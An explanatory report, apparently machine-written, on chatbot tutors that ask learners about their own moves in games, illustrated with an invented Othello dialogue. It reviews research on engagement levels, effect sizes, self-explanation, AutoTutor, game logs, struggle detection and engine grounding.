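# AI tutors that question learners about their own play: design, evidence on learning, and risks in classrooms

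## What a questioning tutor is, with an example

A questioning tutor is a chatbot that teaches mainly by asking the learner questions over several messages. An ordinary chatbot usually answers what the user asks, while a questioning tutor holds the answer back, at least for a while. Both run on large language models, programs that learn to write replies from very large amounts of text. Many people already study with general-purpose chatbots. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, cite more than 900 million weekly users for OpenAI's ChatGPT, and more than a quarter of the messages from its college-age users relate to learning. Some questioning tutors ask about a school exercise, and others ask about the learner's own play, meaning the moves, choices and mistakes the learner has made in a game, puzzle or simulation.

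The board game Othello is a simple example. Two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, they turn the trapped discs over, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. Nobody can turn over a disc in a corner, and according to the British Othello Federation's strategy guide, a corner often protects a group of discs around it. Players usually lose a corner by moving too early to the square diagonally next to it.

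The following conversation is invented. A pupil playing Black puts a disc on b2, diagonally next to the empty top left corner, because the move turns over four white discs. White has a disc further down the same diagonal and immediately takes the corner, a1. The pupil complains to the tutor that White got lucky.

The tutor asks about the pupil's move instead of naming a better one. It begins, "When you went to b2, what did you expect White to do?" The pupil says they expected White to win back a few of the four discs, and that four seemed like a lot. The tutor replies, "White went to a1 instead. Could White have gone there one move earlier? What changed?" The pupil writes that the squares around the corner had all been empty, so White had nothing to trap from there until the pupil played b2. Finally, the tutor asks what rule the pupil would like to try in the next game, and the pupil answers,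 "Before I go next to an empty corner, I check if it lets them in."

If the same pupil asks an ordinary chatbot, "What should I have played?", the chatbot replies that f6 was the best move because b2 gives White the corner. The pupil asks where to go now, plays the square the chatbot names, and asks again on the next move. The advice is correct and comes with a reason, and the pupil will probably finish this game with more discs than if they had to answer a tutor's questions, but they never have to work out why the corner opened up.

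The tutor in the first conversation had to know what had happened on the board to ask its second question. This requires a game record, the stored list of a learner's actions and the resulting states of the game. Giving the tutor checked facts about the game, so that its questions fit what happened, is called grounding. The facts include strategy as well as moves. If the pupil had proposed never playing next to a corner, a tutor that only praised the idea would have taught something false, since the Federation's guide shows that edge squares beside a corner are often good moves. In *StudentSim* (2026), a study of chess, researchers grounded a language model by giving it the position, the player's actual move and the best move according to a chess engine. The model then wrote one or two leading questions in one of four teaching styles. The researchers used these messages to train simulated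 students, which are language models that act as learners so that researchers can test a tutor without people.

The pupil's messages need names too. Explaining why b2 let White in is self-explanation: the learner puts into words why a step or move was right or wrong. "I'm going to b2 because it flips four" would be thinking aloud, a message that states the learner's own reasoning about the task. "What should I have played?" is a solution request, which asks for the answer or the next move. (The line between thinking aloud and solution requests matters a good deal in a study of Connect Four and Othello by Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*.)

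The tutor's second question is scaffolding, temporary help that leaves the learner part of the work and fades as their skill grows. It draws the learner's attention to one square at one moment but leaves the inference to them. A few games later, the tutor might need to ask only "What changed?" The conversation is a small debriefing, a guided discussion after a game or simulation about what happened and why.

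A questioning tutor may still give the answer eventually. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), a mathematics study, instructed Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to ask guiding questions in its first six replies. If the student's equation was still wrong by then, the tutor had to state the correct one and explain it. The chat closed after the eighth reply. A script, not the language model, checked whether the equation was right.

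### Four levels of engagement

All of this falls under active learning, in which the student produces, explains or decides something instead of only receiving it. The category is broad, and underlining a sentence is rather different from arguing with it. *The ICAP Framework* (Chi and Wylie, 2014) sorts what learners visibly do into four levels: interactive, constructive, active and passive.

At the passive level the learner only takes in information, like a pupil who reads that f6 was the best move. At the active level the learner handles the material without adding to it. Chi and Wylie's examples include underlining, copying the steps of a solution and picking an answer from a menu, and a pupil who plays the square the chatbot names is doing much the same. At the constructive level the learner produces something that goes beyond the material, such as a prediction or a justification. At the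 interactive level two partners do this together, taking frequent turns and building on what the other has just said.

Chi and Wylie predict that learning increases with each step up. Their explanation is that a passive learner stores new information in isolation and recalls it only when something specific cues it, while an active learner connects it to what they already know. A constructive learner also infers something new, and an interactive learner draws further inferences from the partner's contributions. They support the ordering with laboratory and classroom studies of note taking, concept mapping and self-explaining. None of these activities is a game, though self-explaining is close to what the tutor asks the Othello pupil to do.

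The conversation with the ordinary chatbot is therefore at the passive and active levels. The conversation with the questioning tutor is at least constructive, since the pupil works out how White got into the corner. It is harder to say whether it is interactive. Chi and Wylie accept a computer program as a partner if its replies are relevant to the content, but they also require both partners to contribute ideas. A tutor that would have sent the same three questions whatever the pupil wrote does not meet the second condition. It would come closer if it responded to the pupil's rule with a position where a square beside the corner is safe, then let the pupil correct the rule.

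The level also depends on the pupil's reply, not on the software. Chi and Wylie count a yes-or-no answer as merely active, and they warn that learners often do less than a task intends. A pupil who answers "dunno" three times has learned nothing from the tutor's questions, but one who silently works out why f6 was better only looks passive. Chi and Wylie concede that visible behaviour is only a proxy for engagement.

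Researchers who apply the framework to chatbots have not settled how to treat its top level, "interactive". *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025) coded 244 learner messages and counted a message as interactive if it built on or challenged the AI's reasoning. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) dropped the label for single messages, on the grounds that every message to a chatbot is already part of an exchange. *From Dialogue to Task* (2026) warns more generally that a scheme for classrooms does not carry over directly to conversations with an AI that adapts as it goes. Two studies can thus report very different amounts of "interactive" engagement from similar conversations. The boundary between active and constructive is more useful for a questioning tutor, because a reader can check in the transcript whether the learner added an idea.

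### Performance with help and without it

The pupil with the ordinary chatbot will probably do better in the current game, but that doesn't show how well the pupil will play the next game alone, which is what a teacher cares about. How well a learner does after the tutor is removed is called unassisted performance. If the next game brings a new position in which a different corner is at risk, success there is near transfer, meaning success on new tasks that resemble the practised one.

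The distinction between learning and performance is much older than chatbots. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning versus performance*, review decades of research and conclude that performance during practice is often an unreliable guide to lasting learning. Chatbots make the problem worse because they may have produced part of the learner's work.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) shows that people can do better while they have an AI assistant and worse once it is removed. In the first experiment, adults worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant that would give them the solution on request, and they solved more of the problems than the others did. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of them, against 74% for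 people who never had it. That comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded anyone who solved too few practice problems, and the assistant could help weak participants avoid exclusion. In a second experiment, the researchers screened people with a test beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

AI help does not always lower later scores. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, letting some use any AI tool and barring the others from AI. The group allowed to use AI scored higher on a test without it straight afterwards, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. Good results with a chatbot can therefore be followed by either a gain or a loss, and only a test without the chatbot can show which.

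Much of the published research lacks a clean test of that kind. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) discuss a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by Deng and colleagues, which found a large benefit of ChatGPT and similar tools for students' academic performance. Yan and colleagues think the figure probably reflects immediate success on the task. According to the blog post *The Wrong Test* (2026), only nine of the 51 studies behind the performance estimate clearly barred ChatGPT during the assessment, nine allowed it, and 33 did not report either way.

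### How to read an effect size

Researchers measure learning in different units, such as discs, marks or solved equations, so they convert their results into a common one, the standard deviation (SD), which measures the spread of scores. In an invented example, pupils without a tutor finish an Othello puzzle with 30 discs on average. The SD is 8, so about two thirds of them finish with between 22 and 38 discs. If pupils with a tutor average 3.2 discs more, the effect is 0.4 SD.

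The table applies the same arithmetic to a small, a medium and a very large effect, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. The third column shows where the average tutored pupil would rank among pupils without a tutor, where the 50th percentile is the middle.

| Effect | Extra discs | Position of the average tutored pupil | Chance that a random tutored pupil beats a random untutored one |
|---|---|---|---|
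| 0.1 SD | 0.8 | 54th percentile | 53% |
| 0.4 SD | 3.2 | 66th percentile | 61% |
| 0.9 SD | 7.2 | 82nd percentile | 74% |

Even with an effect of 0.9 SD, a randomly chosen untutored pupil has about a one in four chance of outscoring a randomly chosen tutored one. Effects can also be negative, as in Liu and colleagues' first experiment (−0.45 SD, from a gap of 17 percentage points and standard deviations of 41 and 34 points in the two groups) and their second (−0.20 SD). In Contractor and Reyes's study, the gains were 0.28 SD on the day and 0.21 SD a week later.

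In *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, Kraft (2020) calls an effect above 0.20 SD large. He based his benchmarks on nearly 750 randomised trials in education, which assign people to the programme or to a comparison group by chance. The median effect in those trials was 0.10 SD. In *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, Kraft (2023) found that 36% of the effects in such trials were below 0.05 SD. By that standard, 0.1 SD is an ordinary result, 0.4 a very good one, and 0.9 a reason to look closely at how the researchers measured it. The statistician Jacob Cohen's conventional labels are higher, with 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, points out that these labels come from social psychology experiments done more than 50 years ago, mostly on American university students.

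However, Kraft's benchmarks apply to standardised achievement tests. A second Othello puzzle, given minutes after the first, is much closer to what the pupil has just practised, so an effect of 0.4 SD on the puzzle is less impressive than the same effect on a national mathematics test.

### Neighbouring tools, and the shortage of direct studies

Several kinds of software resemble a questioning tutor without being one, most commonly general assistants that give learners the answer. The same chatbot can be either, depending on its instructions and what the learner asks for, which is one reason studies of "ChatGPT in education" are hard to interpret.

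A game character that converses through a language model is a questioning tutor only if it asks players about their own play and follows up on their answers. For example, a shopkeeper who chats with the player about dragons would become a tutor by asking why the player sold the shield before the battle and following up on the reply. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (2026) maps 42 papers on characters that use language models, and focuses mainly on how to make their dialogue and behaviour lifelike.

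Engines only score moves. WZebra, an Othello program, can look 20 moves ahead, and in an example from the British Othello Federation it values one opening position at +1.73 for White, a win by about two discs. It could show the pupil precisely how much worse b2 is than the best move. It would not find out that the pupil chose b2 to turn over as many discs as possible, as many novices do, according to the Federation. An engine is still a good source of grounding for a tutor.

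Few studies directly examine tutors that question learners about their own play. Kaşarcı and Yurt (2026), in *Effectiveness of AI-Supported Game-Based Learning*, searched two large databases and found 55 studies of AI in educational games since 2021. Only four were randomised trials, and almost none followed learners beyond eight weeks. Of the 55, 24 relied mainly on language models or other generative AI, and those include talking characters and other tools that need not ask the learner about a move. Most of the stronger evidence comes from school exercises, exams and university courses. These are imperfect substitutes for games, since a tutor can check a fraction problem against its one correct answer, while the merit of a move in Othello depends on what the opponent can do next.

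## Why questions about one's own play should help: theory and studies before chatbots

The argument for questioning learners about their own play is older than chatbots, and the Othello pupil's conversation illustrates each step of it. Playing gives the pupil something to think about, in this case a disc on b2 and a lost corner. The pupil tries to explain the loss and puts it down to luck, which reveals a gap in their understanding. A question about what changed around the corner then gives them a chance to close the gap themselves. But learners can pick up false ideas from a game or explain a mistake without noticing anything new, and a short written explanation might work just as well as a question.

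### Playing is not enough

*Commercial Video Games in School Teaching* (Rüth and Kaspar, 2021) cites earlier research finding that people who play for fun enjoy looking back on their games but seldom gain new insight from it. A game can also leave players with a wrong idea. In the video game *Spore*, players guide a creature from a single cell to life on land and collect points to redesign its body. Real animals do not redesign themselves, and several researchers have warned that the game could give pupils misconceptions about evolution.

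Rüth and Kaspar had 29 tenth-graders play *Spore* in a biology lesson in Germany so that they could critique it. The pupils played in groups of four for about 40 minutes and filled in a worksheet. The teacher then presented statements such as "The game vividly illustrates evolutionary processes", had the pupils place themselves on an imaginary scale across the classroom, and asked about the game's goals and content. In a second study, 17 twelfth-graders played and discussed a history game. Both classes discussed how their game represented its topic and whether it suited school lessons, and the history pupils also brought up stereotypes and violence.

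Neither study had a control group, and the researchers asked pupils how much they thought they knew instead of testing them. Most of the teacher's questions were about the game rather than a particular pupil's decisions in it. The lessons are a realistic example of debriefing in school, but they can't show that debriefing improves learning.

### Explaining one's own moves

Self-explanation has much better evidence, though most of it comes from texts and exercises. In 2018 Bisra and colleagues pooled 64 research reports on prompting learners to explain material to themselves. The average effect was 0.55 SD, according to *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a short review from Clearing House Unterricht at the Technical University of Munich. An effect of that size would put the average prompted learner at about the 71st percentile of learners without prompts.

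I would expect somewhat less for questions about moves in a game.

Prompts raised scores by 0.79 SD when learners were studying a text and by 0.48 SD when they were solving problems, which is closer to playing. Prompts that asked learners to justify something, as "Why did you go to b2?" does, had an effect of 0.42 SD across 20 studies. The format may matter too, since open questions had an effect of 0.56 SD and multiple-choice prompts 0.24 SD, though only two studies tested multiple-choice prompts.

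A few experiments have put self-explanation prompts inside games. In *The effects of self-explanation on game-based learning*, 40 fourth-graders played the same computer game with or without the prompts. Among children who knew little about the topic beforehand, those who received the prompts did significantly better on the test afterwards.

*Decimal Point*, a mathematics game for American middle schools, allows a closer look at the type of prompt. The player travels through an amusement park and plays 24 mini-games. Each has two decimal problems, followed by a question about the player's reasoning, such as how they know which of two numbers is bigger. The questions target common mistakes, such as believing that 0.234 is larger than 0.9 because it has more digits.

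In 2021, researchers randomly assigned 357 fifth- and sixth-graders to explain their reasoning by choosing an explanation from a menu, building one by drag and drop, or typing one in their own words. The pupils who typed learned the most, as McLaren, Richey and colleagues (2022) report in *Focused Self-Explanations Lead to the Best Learning Outcomes*. In the few earlier comparisons inside games, menus had worked better.

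Nobody could mark the typed answers while the class was playing, so the software accepted any answer of more than three words that contained a likely keyword. People later graded the 5,142 answers and judged about four in five to be wrong. These pupils still learned more than their classmates, despite writing mostly wrong explanations and getting almost no useful feedback. Writing an explanation seems to help even when the explanation is poor, but feedback on the mistakes might have helped more.

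Nguyen, Stec and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating ChatGPT's Decimal Skills and Feedback Generation in a Digital Learning Game*, tested whether ChatGPT could mark pupils' answers. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, agreed with the human graders on 75% of the answers, less than the 81% a grader would have reached by marking every answer wrong. It marked 1,118 of the 4,142 wrong answers as correct, including "-0.9 is smaller than 0.6 because it is smaller", apparently because it looked for keywords instead of reasoning. When the researchers asked it for feedback on the wrong answers, it gave an incorrect solution 659 times. They concluded that it was not ready to work with pupils unless a teacher checked its output.

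GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so those error rates are out of date. A questioning tutor still has to judge a learner's explanation before it can choose a sensible follow-up.

### Specific and general questions

A tutor can ask how the last round went or ask about a particular choice. *Development of basic-needs experience and finance-related attitude through game-based learning* (Platz and Juettler, 2025) compared general and specific questions in *Moonshot*, a tabletop game about money. Three to five players each choose a life dream, such as winning at the Olympics. To reach it, they earn and invest money and decide whether to insure against random misfortunes.

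The study involved 293 pupils in 17 German school classes, and the researchers varied two things independently. Some classes played a version that depended more on chance, and others played one with more room for strategy. Between the two rounds of play, some classes had to evaluate their strategies, consider whether these would work with their own money, and think about the wider effects of investment decisions. The instructors asked the other classes only to reflect on the round in general.

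The version of the game mattered much more than the questions. Pupils rated how much freedom of choice they had felt on a five-point scale. Those who played the strategic version averaged 4.15 after specific questions and 4.04 after general ones, while those who played the chance version averaged 3.65 and 3.53. Groups that played the same version but answered different questions did not differ significantly on any measure.

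Platz and Juettler nevertheless conclude that strategic play and specific questions reinforce each other. Their evidence is thin. After the game, pupils who had both scored 3.03 on a four-point scale of attitudes to financial planning, against 2.77 for pupils who had specific questions and played the chance version. But most of that gap existed before the game, when the two groups scored 2.94 and 2.75.

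The study can't show whether reflection helps at all, because every class was asked some kind of question. The researchers also didn't test pupils' knowledge of finance, and the pupils' ratings of their own knowledge fell slightly. *Moonshot* is still one of the closest cases to a questioning tutor, because the specific tasks were about strategies the pupils had just used, but it has no partner who follows up on their answers.

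### What further turns add

Computer tutors that respond to learners existed long before chatbots. When VanLehn reviewed studies of them in 2011, many people expected learning to rise steadily with the amount of interaction. *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning* (VanLehn, 2012) gives the average results for four types of tutoring.

| Type of tutoring | What the tutor responds to | Effect against no tutoring | Number of comparisons |
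|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-based | The final answer | 0.31 SD | 165 |
| Step-based | Each step of the work | 0.76 SD | 28 |
| Substep-based | The reasoning behind a step | 0.40 SD | 26 |
| Human | Whatever the tutor notices | 0.79 SD | 10 |

The rows come from different sets of studies, so they don't show that discussing the reasoning behind a step is worse than commenting on the step. In 11 direct comparisons, substep-based tutors were ahead of step-based ones by 0.16 SD on average, and none of the differences was statistically reliable. Human tutors beat step-based software by only 0.21 SD. Feedback on steps is better than feedback on answers, but finer-grained conversation adds little, a pattern VanLehn calls the interaction plateau.

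In Othello, each move is a step, so a program that marks moves and offers hints works roughly like a step-based tutor. A tutor that asks why the pupil chose b2 is working on the reasoning behind the step. If VanLehn's plateau holds for games, plain feedback on moves may teach about as well as that conversation. It may not hold, because VanLehn's tutors needed tasks whose steps experts could work out in advance, and Othello rarely allows that.

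The benefits also look smaller in ordinary schools. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper pooled 26 reports on tutoring software in school mathematics and found average effects of 0.01 to 0.09 standard deviations. Most of those studies compared the software with regular classroom teaching, which is a harder test than comparing it with no tutoring.

### How AutoTutor chose its next question

AutoTutor, which researchers at the University of Memphis began developing in 1997, was much closer to a modern questioning tutor. Its designers started from about 100 hours of recorded sessions with human tutors, most of whom helped students build a good answer and rarely pointed out misconceptions directly. *AutoTutor and Family* (Nye, Graesser and Hu, 2014) describes the resulting method.

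For every main question, an author wrote between two and ten statements that a good answer should contain, plus up to five common misconceptions. In one question, a boy in a falling lift lets go of his keys, and the learner had to predict what would happen to them and explain why. After each reply, AutoTutor estimated how close its meaning came to each stored statement. It often used latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that infers how similar texts are from the way words occur together in large collections of writing.

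If part of the answer was missing, AutoTutor first asked for more in general terms ("Anything else?"). It then gave a hint ("What about the acceleration of the objects involved?"), and then asked for a single missing word, such as the direction the keys were moving. If none of this worked, it stated the point itself. It moved on as soon as the learner had covered the point, so a strong student needed few questions. A full physics problem could take 30 to 100 turns.

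A later version of AutoTutor repeated the cycle until the student had stated the point, even after AutoTutor had given it away, but students learned about as much as with the earlier version. The designers also tried putting students through two full cycles of hints and prompts, but dropped this because students found it frustrating.

Nye and colleagues estimated that students gained about 0.8 SD more on average with AutoTutor than from reading textbooks or similar material for the same length of time. An early version that taught computer literacy produced a gain of about 0.5 SD overall. The gain was 0.64 SD when students filled in missing words in an explanation, which is much like answering AutoTutor's prompts, but 0.28 SD on questions that required deeper reasoning.

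AutoTutor could choose its questions only because someone had written the expected answers beforehand, which is feasible for a few dozen physics questions but not for every position that can arise in Othello.

### Dialogue against a good explanation

Reading a textbook is also a weak comparison for tutoring, since students may skim the book and it may cover different points. In *When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?*, VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues (2007) designed seven experiments to remove most of the advantage this gives tutoring. College students answered physics questions in writing. Some then discussed their answers with a human tutor, AutoTutor or another dialogue program, while others read a prepared explanation covering the same content.

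When the material suited the students' level, dialogue was generally no better than the prepared explanation. In the last two experiments, students who only read and wrote no answers did about as well as the rest. Dialogue was more effective when students who had never taken college physics worked on material meant for students who had. In one such experiment, students who talked to a human tutor outscored those given the prepared text by 1.64 standard deviations.

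VanLehn and colleagues explain the results with the zone of proximal development, the range of tasks that a person can manage with help but not alone. Dialogue helps within that range, but a student who can already understand the explanation is outside it and gains nothing from having to work the explanation out through a series of questions.

Their review of earlier work includes a study that resembles questioning learners about their own play, in which a tutor used one of four strategies to teach preschool children to assemble a complicated block structure. Children did best on a later test when the tutor gave more help after each failure and less after each success. A strategy that relied on demonstration was less effective. The help was not mainly questions, so the study is better evidence for scaffolding than for asking questions.

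Another study in the review separates the two more clearly. Tutors who usually explained a lot learned to hold back and prompt their students instead. The students then did most of the talking, but they learned no more than before. For the Othello pupil, this suggests that the tutor's questions are worth the time mainly when the pupil would not understand "b2 gives White the corner" or could not use it in the next game. Otherwise, asking three questions may only take longer.

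### Interruption and working memory

Questions also add mental work during play. A person can hold only a small amount of information in working memory at once, and playing already uses it. An Othello player may be comparing four possible moves and White's reply to each, and typing an explanation takes up the same memory. A question in the middle of a good game can also be annoying.

Nguyen and colleagues describe an experiment by Adams and Clark with a game about Newtonian physics. Players who had to explain their reasoning and received feedback on it learned no more than players who did neither, and they completed fewer levels. Nguyen and colleagues also describe two opposing views on how players should give explanations. Johnson and Mayer argue that choosing an explanation from a menu takes less mental effort than composing one and could therefore lead to better learning. Wylie and Chi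 argue that composing the explanation is what makes learners connect the game to what they already know.

The results from *Decimal Point* support Wylie and Chi, since the pupils who typed their explanations learned the most, and typing did not spoil the game for them. But the game asks for an explanation only after the player has solved a problem, when there is nothing else to keep in mind. The physics game and *Decimal Point* differ in many other ways, so timing is only one possible reason for the different results.

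A tutor can also interrupt unnecessarily. A pupil who knows why b2 is dangerous may still play there in a hurry, and discussing corners will not make them more careful. Software has trouble recognising such slips. Zhang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Carelessness Detection using Performance Factor Analysis*, applied two methods to the records of 181 *Decimal Point* players. The older method identifies mistakes by pupils who probably had the skill, based partly on whether they got the next two questions on it right. Their new method relies more on behaviour, such as the time a pupil spent on the question. The two methods did not identify the same errors. Pupils who made more careless errors according to the older method did better on the final test, while those who made more according to the new method did worse.

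A tutor can avoid interrupting play by holding its questions and feedback until play stops. VanLehn describes a tutor for a firefighting simulation that gave no feedback until the fire was out, then replayed the learner's steps and discussed them. *Moonshot* similarly put its questions between rounds. By then a player may not remember why they made a move ten minutes earlier, but a replay at least shows them the situation again.

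## How the tutor is built, from game record to next question

A questioning tutor for a game is usually several programs run in sequence, only some of which use a language model. One program records what the learner does. Others turn the record into text, find a moment worth discussing and look up the facts about it. The tutor then chooses a question and reads the learner's reply. After that, it asks again, gives a hint, explains the mistake or stops. An error in an early step can cause a bad question. If the software gets the board wrong after the Othello pupil's move to b2, the tutor may ask about a threat that doesn't exist.

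### Recording the game as text

A list of moves is enough to rebuild any position in an Othello game, because the rules determine what each move does to the board. Open-ended games need fuller records. In *Wake: Tales from the Aqualab*, a science game for grades 6 to 9, the player is a young marine biologist who takes on jobs such as studying an invasive species. The game logs 33 kinds of player action, 12 kinds of system message and 6 kinds of milestone, each with the time and the state of the game.

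Learners can also share their screen with the tutor. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026), pupils shared their screens with Google's Gemini while solving tasks in Scratch, a programming language made of coloured blocks. One reply pointed out that the pupil had set "right" to 270 degrees, the angle for left. Screen sharing requires no help from the game's developer, so it could work with almost any game. But the model has to work out the moves from a picture and has no record of what happened before sharing began. A log is safer for Othello, where misreading one disc can change which move looks best.

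A text replay is a log rewritten as a readable sequence of actions. Researchers first used text replays to help people label pupils' behaviour quickly, and later gave them to language models. A text replay of the Othello pupil's game might read: "Move 21, after 6 seconds: Black plays b2 and turns over c2, d2, b3 and b4. Move 22: White plays a1 and turns over b2."

The notation used for a board position affects how well a language model reads it. Chess programs usually store a position in FEN, which packs the whole board into one line of letters and digits. Language models struggle to read that line because of how they split text into pieces, according to *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026). A model can therefore look bad at chess when it has only misread the board. An Othello board written as a string of 64 characters could well cause the same problem,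 so a plain list of the squares each side holds is probably worth the extra length.

### Picking the moment

In a game with an engine, software can look for the move to ask about by comparing the engine's score for each of the pupil's moves with its score for the best move available. The move with the largest gap is the obvious candidate, but the raw gap can mislead. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, a study of chess commentary written by language models, Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026) point out that losing the equivalent of a pawn in a level position can turn a draw into a defeat, while the same loss in an overwhelmingly won position changes nothing. They therefore convert engine scores into chances of winning before they compare moves.

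The phase of the game matters too. *StudentSim* skipped the earliest moves when generating tutoring messages for chess, because an opening move reflects a player's preparation and has no single correction. Neither caution rules out b2, which comes in the middle of a close game and gives away a corner.

Most games have no engine to evaluate moves, so the software has to infer from the player's behaviour that something has gone wrong. Liu, Wei and colleagues, in *Integrating Large Language Models and Machine Learning to Detect Struggle*, compared two ways of doing this in the game *Wake*. They cut the logs into text replays of one job each, and two graduate students labelled every replay as struggle or no struggle. The researchers then gave the replays to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and trained XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning method, on 58 numerical features of the same play.

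Kappa measures agreement with the human labels, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o reached 0.70 on the first 200 replays and XGBoost 0.72. The two students reached 0.45 with each other on those replays, then 0.76 and 0.78 on later batches after discussing their differences. Both programs therefore agreed with the human labels almost as well as the students agreed with each other after those discussions.

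GPT-4o's score depended heavily on its instructions. With a broad definition of struggle it scored 0.68, and four annotated examples raised that to 0.70. When the researchers instead added each job's objectives, difficulty and expected steps, the score fell to 0.45, so a tutor's designer can't assume that a longer prompt is better. The researchers suspect that the extra information overwhelmed the model.

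GPT-4o and XGBoost also made different mistakes. GPT-4o missed players who paused for a long time, possibly because the replays gave the time since the session began and the model had to work out the gaps. It also labelled every replay of one job as struggle, because the main character expresses doubt in the script. XGBoost did better on the hardest jobs but failed on two unusual ones with few actions to measure. The researchers combined the two with rules, such as using GPT-4o on easy jobs and XGBoost on hard ones. The combination scored 0.77 on 100 new replays, and each method alone scored 0.69.

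*ClickSight* (2026), a later study of student logs, points out that this is one behaviour in one game. The GPT-4o version dates from November 2024. A pupil can also make a mistake worth discussing without struggling. The Othello pupil plays b2 without hesitation and blames luck for the result, so a struggle detector would probably miss the mistake.

### Supplying checked facts

For b2, the tutor needs the board before and after the move, White's reply, the best alternative and the reason it was better. A language model can produce all of this from memory, but not reliably. Hebbar and colleagues asked six models to explain chess moves to a club-level player, using 325 position-move pairs. They broke each commentary into small claims and had a GPT-5.4 judge check them with chess software. One commentary described a queen move as attacking a bishop that the queen could not reach.

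Without tools, 22.0% of GPT-5.4's checkable claims were wrong. When it could consult an engine and look up piece positions, attacks and legal moves, the figure fell to 9.2%. Its score for recognising bad moves, which also penalises condemning good ones, rose from 12.5 to 97.6 out of 100. The higher score mostly shows that the model could repeat the engine's verdict, which is an ability a tutor needs. The error rates are approximate because the judge accepted some claims that strong human players considered wrong.

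The tools did not make GPT-5.4 better at choosing what to talk about. It covered about 44% of the ideas in expert commentary on the same moves, with or without them. With the tools, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 45% to 58%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its allowance of tool calls on about 30% of the positions and wrote nothing. That is a good reason to run the engine first and put the results in the prompt, as *StudentSim* did. Its prompts included the engine's expected continuation after the player's move as well as after the best one. For the Othello pupil, the continuation after the player's move is the important one, since it contains White's move to a1.

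Chessalyz, a website where chess players upload a finished game and an AI coach asks about its critical moments, is one of the closest products to a questioning tutor. Under a developer's post about it, *We Just Made a Big Upgrade to Chessalyz.ai's Feedback Algorithm*, a user described losing a large advantage by exchanging queens. The user said the better move was a tactic that gave check and attacked the opponent's queen at once, but the coach recommended a pawn capture that would "reinforce your pawn structure". The user objected that this capture left the pawns doubled and isolated. This is a single complaint, but it describes the fault Hebbar and colleagues measured, in which a comment sounds like chess commentary but misses the idea that matters.

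When there is no engine, designers can give the tutor a written solution. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, every prompt contained the correct equation and an explanation written in advance. This is easy for three mathematics problems but impractical for a game with thousands of positions, so some systems use retrieval-augmented generation instead. Software compares the learner's message with passages in a library, finds those closest in meaning and adds them to the prompt.

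Learners rarely describe their problem well enough for such a search. Cohn, Rayala and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing Student-Agent Interactions Using Log-Contextualized Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, worked with pairs of high school pupils who were programming a simulated truck to speed up, cruise and brake at a stop sign. A pupil might say "put that position block there", which means little without the screen. In their method, log-contextualised retrieval, a language model summarises the conversation together with the log of what the pupils were building, and the software searches with that summary instead of the pupils' words.

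The researchers tested the method on 216 stretches of work, using a physics textbook and a computing textbook as the library. They repeated the test with five embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that a computer can compare meanings. GPT-4o judged which search had found the more useful passage. The new method won more often than it lost with four of the five models. It won 62% of comparisons and lost 21% with a Microsoft model, but won 22% and lost 69% with the smaller of two OpenAI models. Across all five, it won about 43% and lost 38%.

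When one pair of pupils argued over whether they needed help, a search using their words found a passage about a 1990s cartoon, while a search using the summary found one on scientific modelling. The one heavy loss probably came from the library, since summaries about trucks and code blocks matched poorly with general textbooks that also covered thermodynamics and memory management. The judge is another weak point, because its decisions matched those of two of the researchers only moderately well.

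Cohn and colleagues' own agent, Copa, searched 15 short passages about the truck task instead of the textbooks. Before searching, it compared the pupils' program with an expert's. The 18 pupils who tried Copa liked that "it knew what we were doing", but several wanted "a straight answer", and some resorted to trial and error when a suggestion made their program worse. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether anyone learned more.

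Closeness in meaning is also the wrong measure for some games. *Oops, Not Now* (Li, Maram and colleagues, 2026) introduces PEARL, a help agent for *Parallel*, a puzzle game about parallel programming, in which several processes run at the same time. Players coordinate moving arrows by placing signals and linking them. One misplaced link can turn a solution into a deadlock, yet an ordinary text search rates two boards that differ by one link as almost identical.

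PEARL therefore stores each board as a list of ones and zeros, one for every possible link between zones, and counts the entries on which two boards differ. An eight-zone level needs 64 entries. PEARL uses this count to find similar boards from other players, including players who went on to solve the level. In Othello, this would mean finding an earlier pupil who lost a corner in nearly the same position and then learned to avoid it. PEARL also draws on 133 expert notes about good and bad moves.

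### Five types of question

With the facts in hand, the tutor can ask about b2 in several ways.

| Type | Example after b2 | What the answer reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did you | "Why did you choose b2?" | The pupil's goal | The pupil may make up a reason afterwards |
| What did you expect | "What did you think White would do after b2?" | Whether the pupil considered White's reply | The pupil may not remember |
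| What if | "If you had played f6, could White have taken a1?" | Whether the pupil sees what opened the corner | The tutor must have the right answer |
| Compare two moves | "What does b2 give White that f6 doesn't?" | Which differences the pupil notices | It names the better move |
| State a rule | "What will you check before you play next to a corner?" | Whether the pupil can use the lesson again | The rule may be too broad |

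The tutor can use the rules and the engine to check answers to the what-if and comparison questions. It can't check a "why" answer, but that answer explains what the pupil was trying to do, which is the one fact missing from the game record. A pupil who chose b2 to turn over four discs needs a different conversation from one who saw the danger and thought White would miss it. "What did you expect?" is a good opening question because it is specific, gives nothing away and often gets the pupil to explain their goal too.

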